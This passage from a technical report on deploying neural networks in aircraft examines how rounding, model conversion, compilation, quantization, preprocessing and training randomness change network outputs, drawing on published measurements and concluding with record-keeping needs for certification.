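Many detections have enough margin that small numerical differences don't change them. *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026) ran networks that measure cucumbers on a laptop and two small computers, and compared the results. In 32-bit arithmetic, one of the small computers, an NVIDIA Jetson, reproduced the laptop's boxes exactly. In 16-bit arithmetic, the worst overlap was still 0.946. But the detectors' outlines of the fruit agreed less well across platforms, with a worst overlap of 0.447. The test was also an easy one for boxes,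 because this type of detector doesn't use non-maximum suppression.

### When an output becomes an input

If a network processes each image separately, an error in one frame has no effect on the next. Feedback changes this. Let e_t be the error at step t, let each step multiply it by a, and let new rounding add at most r:

e_(t+1) ≤ a · e_t + r

If a is 0.9 and r is 0.001, the error never exceeds 0.01. If a is 1, the bound rises by 0.001 at every step. If a is 1.1, the bound passes 100 after about 100 steps.

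Recurrent networks feed their own results back in. One such network in *Spec2Weights* finds distances in a maze by repeating the same small convolution. In 32-bit arithmetic it stays exact for up to 1.39 million steps, but in 16-bit arithmetic it gives wrong answers from step 684.

In an object tracker, earlier decisions feed back into later ones. Suppose a tracker shows an aircraft to the pilot only after three detections in a row. If the target model misses the aircraft in the second frame, the count restarts and the aircraft appears in frame five instead of frame three. At six frames per second, that is a delay of a third of a second. A tracker that tolerates single misses would hide the difference.

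A control loop can shrink a small difference or amplify it. A controller that steers back towards a path corrects small differences as it does other disturbances, so a is below 1. But if the controller must choose whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a tiny difference near the point where the choice switches can send two otherwise identical aircraft along different paths. Lauter and Volkova's method took a tenth of a second to bound the rounding error of a small network used to analyse a pendulum controller, but the bound covers only one evaluation of the network, not how the error changes as the loop repeats.

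### Evidence from language models

The best measurements of feedback come from language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In greedy decoding, which has no random step, the program takes the token with the highest score, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four such models in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They compared 32-bit numbers with two 16-bit formats, half precision (10 fraction bits) and bfloat16 (7 fraction bits). The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the configurations, in percentage points, for a set of 30 competition mathematics problems and a set of 500 other mathematics problems.

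| Model | 30 problems, bfloat16 | 30 problems, half precision | 30 problems, 32-bit | 500 problems, bfloat16 | 500 problems, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, which gives a small difference more chances to grow. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but in another run "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The two runs then continued from different texts. The most striking figure, 9.15 points, amounts to fewer than three problems, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied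 by only about one point, although 99.6% of its texts differed between configurations.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between a language model's top two token scores and how much numerical errors shift it when the GPU type changes. Of 2.6 million tokens, about 1% had a gap below 0.1, and roughly one in 10,000 had a gap below 0.001. In bfloat16, changing the GPU type typically shifted the gap by 0.06, and the output text differed on 31% to 100% of problems. In 32-bit arithmetic, the typical shift was below 0.00004, and the text differed on at most 0.51% of problems. Reducing the errors tenfold cut the number of changed tokens about tenfold, but the researchers found no precision at which changes stopped completely.

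Yuan and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to other kinds of network. A small vision network makes one pass per image, so a changed decision can't spread inside it as it does when a network generates text from its own earlier output. Schlögl and colleagues rarely saw a label change on natural images, and the deviations did not show up in test accuracy. The accuracy figures above therefore can't be used as estimates for a traffic detector, but the comparison between gaps and errors still applies, as does the warning about 16-bit arithmetic. Rare changes also add up in a detector. One that processes fifty tiles per frame at six frames per second handles about 1.1 million tiles an hour, so a change in one tile per million would mean about one change an hour.

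### Average accuracy and individual decisions

A change in number format can alter many individual results while barely changing average accuracy. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave 100 arithmetic problems to the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in both 16-bit formats. It solved 27 with bfloat16 and 28 with half precision. But it solved nine problems only with bfloat16 and ten only with half precision, so 19 results changed between correct and incorrect.

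The number of changes depends on the model's confidence. Only 2% of results changed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved 66% of the problems. Du and colleagues also looked at where texts first diverged in a smaller model, TinyLlama. The median gap between the top two scores at those points was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 in texts that stayed the same. The errors accumulated in earlier layers were about the same size in both groups.

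A program can compute this gap while it runs to identify close decisions. When Du and colleagues recomputed TinyLlama's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic wherever the gap was below 0.001, the number of identical texts rose from 41 to 63 out of 100. In 29 of the other texts, the gap at the first difference was already above 0.001, because errors from earlier layers had made the two versions' results differ.

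## What do conversion, compilation and quantization change?

Software rewrites a trained network several times before it runs on the flight computer. A mistake in any of these steps can produce a different function, whereas rounding only makes two machines compute slightly different values of the same function. A developer typically exports the trained model to an exchange format, switches off the parts used only in training, and compiles the result for the target processor. Many developers also replace 32-bit numbers with 8-bit integers.

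### Exporting the network

The most popular exchange format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which defines a graph, data types and a set of standard operators. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical ONNX converter's work into five stages: loading the model, replacing each operator with its ONNX equivalent, simplifying the graph, writing the file and checking it. For PyTorch models, whose graph can change from input to input, the converter may run the model on an example and record the operators it executes. If the Python code contains a branch that depends on the input, the file will contain only the branch that the example took.

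Frameworks don't all divide a computation into the same operators. PyTorch has one function that finds the largest value in each row together with its position, for example, while ONNX needs two operators for this. The ONNX operators also change over time. By 2023 there had been 18 versions, with 149 additions and 217 updates. (A later section discusses how ambiguous ONNX is as a specification.)

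If the converter doesn't support an operator, it usually stops with an error, which is easy to notice. *An Empirical Study on Deployment Faults of Deep Learning Based Mobile Applications* (2021) reports that developers fixed 13.6% of conversion faults by changing the original model, mainly because of unsupported operations and wrong data sizes. A developer who replaces an operator to avoid the error has a new model, and has to show that the earlier test results still apply to it.

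Wrong settings are harder to notice, because the converted model still runs. Suppose a three-by-three convolution moves across a 512-pixel tile in steps of two pixels. TensorFlow's automatic padding adds one column of zeros on the right, while a PyTorch layer with a padding of 1 adds one on each side. Both produce 256 columns of output, so there is no error, but every window in PyTorch starts one pixel further left than in TensorFlow.

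Pooling operators can round the size of their output up or down. *SysNoise* lists this difference among the common mismatches between training and deployment. In a standard ResNet, the first pooling operator reduces 112 columns to 56 or 57, depending on the rounding rule. The network runs with either width because it averages over all positions at the end.

Data layout can also cause faults. PyTorch normally stores an image channel by channel, while TensorFlow keeps the channels of each pixel together. If a network flattens this data into a list and the converter changes the list's order without reordering the next layer's weights to match, weights are applied to the wrong values.

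### Leaving training mode

Some operators behave differently during training and inference. The most common is batch normalization, which rescales the values in a channel:

y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The network learns γ and β during training, when μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the current batch of images. In flight, μ and σ² should be fixed averages that the framework saved during training.

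Suppose γ is 2, β is 1, the saved mean is 0.3 and the square root is 0.5. An x of 0.2 then gives 0.6. If the developer exports the operator in training mode and the current batch has a mean of 0.1 and the same variance, the same x gives 1.4. In the traffic detector, the output for one tile could depend on the clouds in the other tiles. A test that only repeats the same frame would not reveal the fault, because the output would be the same every time.

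Frameworks also have different defaults for ε, the small constant that prevents division by zero. The default is 0.001 in Keras, a framework closely linked to TensorFlow, and 0.00001 in PyTorch. If the variance is 0.001 and a converter wrongly uses PyTorch's default instead of Keras's, the normalized value grows by about 41%.

Dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, must also be off in flight. If it stays on, the same image can give different outputs from one run to the next.

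### Converting between frameworks

*DeltaNN* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) measured how often conversion changes a network's answers. The study used three image classifiers (MobileNetV2, ResNet101 and InceptionV3) in four frameworks: PyTorch, Keras, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, a version of TensorFlow for small devices. It converted each classifier from every framework to every other, usually through ONNX, for a total of 36 conversions. It then ran 5,500 images through the original and converted models and compared their top labels.

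Eleven conversions crashed, fifteen changed some labels and ten changed none. In eleven of the fifteen, more than 35% of the labels changed.

| Conversion | Labels that changed |
|---|---|
| Between PyTorch and TensorFlow or TensorFlow Lite | None |
| TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite | 3–10% |
| TensorFlow to Keras | 35% for ResNet101, 49% for MobileNetV2; InceptionV3 crashed |
| PyTorch to Keras, MobileNetV2 | 83% |
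| TensorFlow Lite to Keras, ResNet101 | 100% |
| Keras to TensorFlow | All three models crashed |

*Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) closely examined one of the milder cases, the conversion of InceptionV3 from TensorFlow to TensorFlow Lite. The conversion changed the labels of 240 of the 5,500 images (about 4%), including one from black grouse to bee. The weights should have been identical, but they differed by 0.0003 on average and by 0.011 at most. Copying the original weights into the converted model eliminated all the differences in labels.

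This shows that small weight differences caused the changes in that model. Louloudakis and colleagues suggest that floating-point rounding may have produced them, but 32-bit rounding changes a weight between 1 and 2 by at most 0.00000006, which is far too little to explain a difference of 0.011. The converter may instead have stored the weights with fewer bits or merged them with other constants.

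Small weight differences are a poor explanation for the largest failures. With 1,000 possible labels, even random guessing would match the original model's output on about five of the 5,500 images. A model that matches on none of them probably has a structural fault, such as a label list shifted by one place.

The team's later work supports this. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that tries to repair a converted model by comparing it with its source. The program checks the preprocessing, input dimensions, weights, settings such as padding, data shapes and graph structure. In the conversion that changed every label, it found wrong padding settings and extra output nodes. Small weight differences accompanied changes to about 3% to 10% of labels. *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations* (Louloudakis, 2025) reports that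 the program repaired 14 of 15 faulty conversions (93%). The program needs a source model that still runs and test images for comparing the two models, both of which an aircraft developer would normally have.

Failure rates depend heavily on the conversion tools. Jajal and colleagues converted models from the Hugging Face website from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX. Conversion crashed or gave a wrong result for only 5% of them, and 20 of 1,605 (about 1%) ran but behaved differently. Randomly generated networks behaved differently in 320 of 3,544 cases (9%). The *DeltaNN* conversions often included a second step, from ONNX to another framework, that used less common tools. A developer who exports a common design to ONNX and runs it from there avoids that step, but an unusual design may still fail to convert correctly.

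These rates also depend on what counts as a difference. Jajal and colleagues found no established tolerance. They counted a model as wrong if any output differed by at least 0.0000001, while another testing tool allows a difference of 0.001.

They also sorted 200 faults that users had reported in the two main ONNX converters. In 74% of the reports, the fault was in the step that replaces the model's operators with ONNX operators. The converter crashed in 56% and produced an incorrect model in 33%. A faulty flight model can therefore pass if the only checks are that the file is valid and runs.

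### What a compiler changes

A model compiler imports the graph, simplifies it and generates code for a specific processor. One common simplification, operator fusion, combines neighbouring operators into one. After training, batch normalization is just a multiplication and an addition, so the compiler can merge it into the convolution before it:

w′ = w · γ / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = (b − μ) · γ / √(σ² + ε) + β

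With the values from the earlier example, the weight changes from 0.1 to 0.4 and the constant b from 0 to −0.2. An input of 2 gives 0.6 both before and after the change. The function is the same in exact arithmetic, but the rounding changes because the machine now stores different weights and skips an intermediate result.

Another simplification is constant folding, in which the compiler uses the developer's computer to calculate in advance whatever doesn't depend on the image. A few of the flight model's roundings therefore happen on that computer instead of the aircraft's. "Fast math" lets the compiler break the IEEE 754 rules for speed, for instance by reordering sums.

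Louloudakis and colleagues tested the compiler TVM at three optimization levels, the highest of which included fast math. They ran the unconverted models on four GPUs, from a server card to the chip on a small mobile board. Neither the optimization level nor the device changed any top label. That fits the 75-platform study, where labels rarely changed. However, the TVM test checked only the top labels of three classifiers, and many outputs may have changed without affecting the label.

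*DiTOX* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) used a closer comparison and did find differences. It tested the ONNX Optimizer, a separate program that simplifies ONNX files, on 130 published models. With default settings, the optimizer crashed or produced an unusable model in 12 cases. The top label never changed, but 28 of 93 classifiers ranked some of the other labels differently after optimization. For half of the affected designs, this happened on only about one image in 5,500, so ordinary rounding could explain it. For one version of ResNet-50, however, the ranking of the top ten labels changed on 13% of the images.

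Most of the ranking changes were traced to the program silently upgrading old files to a newer version of the format. The rest were traced to batch normalization, which the program wrote out as separate operators for some models instead of merging it into the convolution.

The effect on object detectors matters more for an aircraft. Optimizing the detector YOLOv3 barely changed which objects it found, with an agreement score of 99.45%, but the boxes it drew before and after optimization overlapped by only 84.81% on average. In a traffic detector, a misplaced box could give the pilot the wrong direction to another aircraft even if the label is correct.

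Researchers also look for compiler faults by creating unusual test networks. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) takes patterns from the test files of TVM and ONNX Runtime, a program that runs ONNX models, and uses them to search for unreported optimization bugs. Louloudakis instead inserted faults into the generated GPU code. Faults in conditions, such as "less than or equal" in place of "less than", and drastic changes of number type considerably affected the networks' answers. Testing with ordinary images can therefore reveal some compiler faults, but it may miss those that affect only rare inputs.

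Optimization can also make a network slower. The highest level of optimization made the PyTorch models 3.8% to 8.4% faster than the lowest on the server, and 17% to 54% faster on a laptop. But it made MobileNetV2 about 81% slower on the mobile board, and InceptionV3 ran 36% slower on an NVIDIA Xavier, a small computer for machines such as robots.

Louloudakis and colleagues suspect that the smaller devices ran short of GPU memory, but they didn't test this. When they switched on optimizations one at a time for two of the models, none changed the running time by more than about 5%, so the large slowdowns probably come from combinations. A developer whose program has to meet a deadline in flight therefore can't predict its running time by adding up the effects of separate optimizations, and has to measure the complete program on the flight hardware.

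### The image before it reaches the network

A perfectly converted network can still give different answers if it receives different pixels. Training images usually come from compressed files such as JPEGs. Programs decode these with an inverse cosine transform, and some libraries use a faster version that gives slightly different colours. The program then resizes the image. The nearest-neighbour method copies the closest pixel, while the bilinear method takes a weighted average of the four closest. At a point halfway between a black pixel (0) and a white one (255), nearest-neighbour gives 0 or 255 and bilinear gives about 128. Two libraries can also give different results for methods with the same name.

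Colour formats also differ. Many hardware decoders produce NV12, which stores brightness for every pixel but shares colour information among neighbouring pixels. It uses 12 bits per pixel instead of the usual 24, and converting it back to red, green and blue can't fully restore the original. The lost colour could matter more for an aircraft that covers only a few pixels than for a large object.

*SysNoise* measures such effects on more than 20 models, most of them for vision. The team trained classifiers with NVIDIA's DALI decoder and tested them with four decoders and eleven ways of resizing. They also changed pooling, number formats and the calculation of detection boxes. These changes reduced performance by up to 9.97% in classification and 10.67% in detection. Resizing and the method detectors use to enlarge their intermediate results had some of the strongest effects. Larger models within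 a family tended to lose less accuracy. Varying the training images and training on deliberately misleading ones, two common ways of making networks more robust, helped little.

*Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) separates the effects of the decoder and the resizing method by varying one while keeping the other fixed. *RobustMQ* (2023) tests quantized networks with three decoders and seven resizing methods. Combining quantization with these input changes is realistic for avionics, where the number format and the input path may change together.

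The camera also processes the picture, for example by removing noise and balancing the colours. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon et al., 2021) compared the same classifier on several phones that photographed nearly identical scenes. For 14% to 17% of the images, at least one phone gave a different classification. Much of the disagreement came from image processing and compression formats. Additional training that targeted these variations reduced the disagreement by 75%.

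The developer of a flight system can avoid many of these differences because it controls the camera and the software. It can record training images with the flight camera and resize and rescale them with the flight code. But if the training set consists of compressed recordings and the flight camera delivers raw frames, a test on the recordings doesn't cover the whole input path.

### From 32 bits to 8

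Quantization makes larger changes than the rounding errors of earlier sections, and makes them on purpose. An 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit number, and many processors multiply such integers much faster. A common rule for converting a number x is

Q(x) = round(x/s) − z

The scale s is the size of one step, and the zero point z shifts the range of integers. The program recovers an approximate value of x by computing s · (Q(x) + z).

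Suppose the values lie between −1 and 1 and z is 0. Eight bits give 256 integers, from −128 to 127, with 255 steps between them, so s = 2/255, or about 0.00784. For x = 0.30, x/s is 38.25. The machine stores 38 and reads it back as about 0.298. The error can be as large as half a step, or 0.0039, which is more than 200,000 times the largest rounding error of a 32-bit number near 0.30.

The zero point is useful when the range isn't centred on zero. If an activation function outputs values from 0 to 6, then s = 6/255 and z = 128. A value of 1.5 becomes 64 − 128 = −64, which the program reads back as 1.506. Some tools, including TensorFlow Lite, add z in the first step instead of subtracting it. A converter that copies z without reversing its sign shifts every value by 2 · z · s, which is more than the whole range in this example.

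Developers know the weights in advance, but the intermediate results depend on the image. The three main quantization methods differ in how they handle these intermediate results.

| Method | Scales for intermediate results | Weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | The program computes them from each input as it runs | Rounded after training | Extra work in flight, and the step size depends on the input |
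| Static | The developer fixes them using sample images | Rounded after training | Values outside the expected range are cut off |
| Quantization-aware training | Fixed before flight | Training adapts them to the rounding | Training has to continue or start again, and it produces a new model |

Suppose the values in a layer normally lie between −1 and 1, but sun glare raises one of them to 10. The dynamic method widens the range to between −10 and 10, so the step grows to 0.078 and the program reads 0.30 back as 0.314. The static method keeps its smaller steps but reduces the 10 to 0.996. Either error could affect the detection, so the sample images need to include such conditions. An advantage of the static method for flight is that its scales are constants, so engineers can inspect them beforehand and the program doesn't have to compute them.

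Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding in the forward pass, so the loss includes its effects. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would stop the weights from changing, so the backward pass usually treats it as if it left the number alone. This often preserves more accuracy than the other two methods. But it moves the weights, so measurements on the original 32-bit model no longer describe the network that will fly. (Measured results for helicopter networks in reduced precision follow in a later section.)

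### When integers give the same answer everywhere

Integer addition is exact as long as the result fits into the available bits. If z is 0 for both the weights and the inputs, a convolution becomes

Σ w · x ≈ s_w · s_x · Σ Q(w) · Q(x)

The sum on the right contains only integers, so neither the number of cores nor the width of the vector registers can change it. This removes the main cause of the differences between processors. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra found that switching kernels on a Raspberry Pi changed all of their 32-bit outputs, but that with 8-bit quantization the results did not depend on the kernel.

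The guarantee depends on two rules. The first determines how the machine handles overflow, which can occur even in the example above. For x = 1, x/s is 127.5, which normally rounds to 128, but the largest signed 8-bit integer is 127. A machine that saturates stores 127, which represents 0.996, while one that wraps around stores −128, which represents −1.004.

Saturation can also make the order of addition matter again. With 8-bit integers, 100 + 100 − 100 gives 27 from left to right, because the first sum stops at 127. Computing 100 − 100 first gives 100. Wrapping around gives 100 in either order, but it gives a badly wrong answer if the final total doesn't fit. Processors usually avoid the problem by adding the products of 8-bit integers in 32 bits, which leaves room for at least 131,071 products. A 16-bit sum can overflow after two.

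The second rule is about rounding. After the sum, the processor multiplies by a combination of scales and rounds the product back to 8 bits for the next layer. If the product is exactly 2.5, one processor may round it to 2 and another to 3. Processors may also store the multiplier with different precision.

Such differences occur in practice. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network*, a 2021 blog post, reports that Android's tests for phone hardware allowed quantized results to be off by one unit, and by three for the larger network MobileNet. Android had relaxed the tests after chip makers objected to a stricter version that their hardware didn't meet. A driver update could therefore change a network's outputs and still pass the tests.

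An "8-bit" network may still use floating-point numbers in some operators, such as the final softmax, and dynamic quantization usually computes its scales in floating point. To get identical results on two machines, a developer has to fix the number format, rounding and overflow behaviour of every operator. Identical results don't make the network more accurate, since both machines then make the same quantization errors.

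### Pruning

Pruning removes weights or whole channels that seem to contribute little. Removing a weight that is exactly zero doesn't change the function, but removing a small nonzero weight can. For example, a weight of 0.01 with an input of 5 contributes 0.05 to the sum, which is more than ten times the largest quantization error in the example above.

Setting scattered weights to zero saves time only if the processor can skip them. Removing whole channels makes the matrices smaller, so the network runs faster on most hardware. But this changes the network more, and developers usually train it further to recover its accuracy, as Li and colleagues did with VGG-16. The extra training changes the remaining weights, so the developer has to test the pruned network as a newly trained model before converting it.

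## How much does the training environment shape the network?

Repeating a network's original training gives it different weights, just as further training after pruning does. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) trained a small network 1,000 times with the same data, code and settings. The runs differed only in the order in which a GPU's parallel units added numbers, yet no two networks finished with the same weights.

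### Randomness from the developer and from the tools

Developers deliberately add some randomness to training. They start from random weights so that similar units learn different things, shuffle the images, and randomly crop or mirror them to get more variety from limited data (data augmentation). A random-number generator produces this randomness, so a developer can repeat it by starting the generator from the same number, called a seed.

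The tools add randomness that no seed controls. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists kernel timing and the varying order of parallel sums as causes, and both also affect inference. In training, processes that load images in parallel may also finish in a different order from run to run, which changes the batches.

Moving training to different equipment also changes the result, even if each setup reproduces its own results exactly. Donaghy and colleagues point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different random sequences from the same seed, and that standard data loaders order the batches differently when the number of machines changes. Adding machines also changes where sums are split. The *CertiSum* team ran a language model on four GPUs instead of two, and some of its predictions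 changed before any training. *CertiSum* reports 18 times as many changed predictions with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A new library version can have a similar effect by selecting different kernels.

### How a last-bit difference grows

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer image classifier twice with every source of randomness under control, changing only one first-layer weight by the smallest step a 32-bit number allows. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training images, 2.33 after two, and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both networks were about 90% accurate. Over many runs, one-bit changes like this produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources of randomness combined.

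The difference can grow because training is a feedback loop, in which each update starts from the weights that the last one produced. For a single weight w, the update is

w_(t+1) = w_t − η · g(w_t)

where g is the slope of the loss and η sets the size of the step. If two runs differ by a small amount δ_t, the next difference is approximately

δ_(t+1) ≈ (1 − η · h) · δ_t + r_t

Here h is the curvature of the loss, or how fast its slope changes, and r_t is any new rounding difference. In a valley of the loss, h might be 2. With η = 0.1, the factor is then 0.8 and differences shrink toward zero. On a ridge between two valleys, h might be −2, which makes the factor 1.2. A difference of 0.00000006 would then grow to about 5 in 100 updates, and the two runs would descend into different valleys.

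A single forward pass has no such loop. In Summers and Dinneen's classifier, an error passes through 14 layers once, whereas training takes about 49,000 updates. When they tested a single operation, the randomness of its kernels changed the output by 0.003%. An error that small matters mainly when the network is already close to making a different decision.

Real training is more complicated than the formula. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 20-layer classifier identically except for one disturbance at a chosen moment. Disturbing a single weight at the start could send the copies into different valleys, so that a blend of their weights had a higher loss than either copy. But the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, and the same disturbance had much less effect after only 0.5% of the training. After the halfway point,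 only very large disturbances, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, still sent the copies into different valleys.

Summers and Dinneen, by contrast, trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes and still found nearly the full variation. The two results are compatible, because Summers and Dinneen left the randomness on for the remaining passes and compared accuracy rather than valleys. A developer who controls only the start of training therefore can't expect to get the same network.

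Some networks differ little after training. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 1,000 networks for only ten passes through the training data. The networks had similar losses, and with deterministic inference their outputs differed from the reference by about four parts in a million on average.

### Similar averages, different decisions

Pham and colleagues trained six image classifiers with up to eleven combinations of library versions, 16 times per combination, on one type of GPU. They did this with default settings and again with fixed seeds, which left only the randomness from the tools. For five of the classifiers, the table shows the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of 16 runs.

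| Network | Weights and other parameters | Default settings | Fixed seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 7,206 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet5 | 107,786 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 565,386 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 857,706 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36,536,884 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fixing the seeds helped the small networks greatly but made no clear difference for the three larger ones. With random initial weights, four of the 16 LeNet5 runs barely learned anything. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by the same team, 83.8% did not know or were not sure that tools cause any variation.

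In the 16 fixed-seed runs of WideResNet, accuracy on pictures of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, but the test set had only 21 camels, so the worst network recognised 8 and the best 19. The test set had 2,500 images in total, a quarter of the usual number. If errors on different images are independent, the smaller test set alone doubles the standard deviation of the scores.

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of randomness by training ResNet-50 five times under each condition on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Average accuracy was 76.60% with only tool randomness and 76.61% with only the developer's. But two networks from the same condition disagreed on 14.68% of images with tool randomness and 14.89% with the developer's. Having both kinds at once made little difference, so removing only one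 achieves little.

The results also varied more for some categories than for others. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the standard deviation for one category was up to 23 times that of overall accuracy. Each category has only a hundredth of the test images, which alone would make its standard deviation about ten times as large, even if all categories were equally hard. In a set of celebrity portraits, men with the attribute the network had to find made up 0.8% of the training images. The rate at which networks missed the attribute in men varied up to 4.6 times as much as the overall rate. A traffic detector could have a similar problem with gliders. If they are rare in both the training and test images, a developer may be unable to tell whether a retrained network has really become worse at finding them.

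### Is the variation harmful?

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in test scores is luck. He trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. When he split the test images in half, the quarter of networks that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

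If ε_i is the share of networks that get image i wrong, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of the score on n images is

(1/n²) · Σ ε_i · (1 − ε_i)

For Jordan's networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, slightly less than he measured. He attributes the difference to real variation in quality between the networks, and uses it to estimate that their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

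For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan derives a simpler approximation: the variance in error rate between training runs is the average error rate divided by twice the number of test images. It assumes that if 30% of the trained networks call an image an aircraft, about 30% of such images do show one. A classifier with a 2% error rate on 10,000 tiles would then make about 200 errors, with a standard deviation of 10 between training runs, so a retrained network with 210 errors would not necessarily be worse.

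*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) found that networks with equally good scores on ordinary test images can behave differently on unfamiliar ones, even if only their random seeds differ. For example, networks that detect diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data. The training images don't determine which of many equally good solutions a network learns, and these solutions may rely on different visual cues.

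Jordan's measurements support this. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated that their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs, but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. With that much variation, a group of 50 networks would typically include two that differ by more than one point on sketches. BERT-Large, a large language model, was another exception. After further training on a small task, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 points even on test data similar to the training data.

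Jordan's result is therefore good evidence that average performance under familiar conditions depends little on the training run, provided that training is stable and long enough. Individual decisions can still vary between runs. Only 36.2% of the networks classified one of his test images correctly, so whether a given network recognised it was largely a matter of chance. D'Amour and colleagues show that equal test scores are weak evidence of equal behaviour in new conditions, but they don't show that a retrained network is usually worse. Neither study measured how much traffic detectors from different training runs would differ in haze or over snow, so a developer would have to train several networks and compare them on such images.

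### What exact repetition costs

Bit-reproducible training produces identical weights on every run. The overhead depends on how much of the equipment is allowed to change.

| Source | What may change between runs | Cost compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Nothing | About 15% slower |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Nothing | 1% to 111% more GPU time for ten common networks |
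| Shanmugavelu and colleagues | Nothing | 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18 |
| *CertiSum* | Number of GPUs, AMD or NVIDIA | 12% to 77% slower than ordinary 4-bit training |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Type of processor, number of machines | 5.2 to 6.8 times slower |

In Zhuang and colleagues' worst case, a six-layer network with unusually large convolutions took almost 7.5 times as long to train deterministically on an old P100 GPU. The slowdown can be very small if only a few operators make training unrepeatable. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) describes a network in which replacing one part of the backward pass made training repeatable on the same hardware and added about 1% to the training time, compared with 20% to 30% for PyTorch's general deterministic setting.

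*CertiSum* checked whether AMD and NVIDIA GPUs agreed over 200 updates, far fewer than a full training run. Donaghy and colleagues trained a complete language model on 48 GPUs for about a month and published a hash of the model's state after every update. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file does. Anyone can replay a single update on one ordinary computer and compare the hashes, so many people can share the work of checking the run.

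Standard deterministic settings guarantee much less. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that PyTorch's setting covers only one release on one platform. Intel's oneMKL library repeats its results only if the program, instruction type and number of threads stay the same. The documentation may also be wrong. PyTorch's documentation led Shanmugavelu and colleagues to expect a deterministic version of one operator, but they got an error when they requested it.

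### Consequences for an aircraft programme

A developer who wants to repeat a training run, or explain why a repeat turned out differently, needs a record of at least the following details.

| Detail of the learning environment | Reason to record it |
|---|---|
| Initial weights, seeds and random-number generator | One seed can give different numbers on different processors |
| Images, their order and their random alterations | Parallel loading or more machines can change the order |
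| Processor model, number of processors and division of work | These affect how the machine splits long sums |
| Versions of the framework, libraries, compiler and driver | An update may select other kernels |
| Number format, deterministic settings and kernels used | The framework may otherwise choose kernels by timing them |
| Saved versions of the network, their hashes and the rule for choosing one | These show where a repeat diverged and which network the developer kept |

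Deterministic settings make bugs easier to find and let an auditor with the same equipment confirm that the declared data and code produced the weights. But they only reproduce an arbitrary one of the many networks that training could have produced, and that network may be poor. Settings on the training cluster also don't affect how the flight computer rounds. To learn how much the networks vary, the developer has to train several with different seeds. Picking the one with the best test score mostly selects for luck, as Jordan's split test shows, so the developer needs to test the chosen network on a fresh set of images.

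If retraining reproduces every weight exactly, the result is the same trained model, and matching hashes prove this for practical purposes. Otherwise the retrained model is a new item to verify, even if the data and code are unchanged. The requirements and the checks on the images still apply, but the developer has to repeat the tests on the trained model, recalculate its margins and rounding bounds, choose new quantization scales and test the new target model. The developer also has to establish any performance bound for the new weights, although such a bound need not depend on how training went, as a later section explains. If an earlier flight test showed that the old network could find a particular glider, the new network has to find it too.

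## Which processors can fly, and what variability do they bring?

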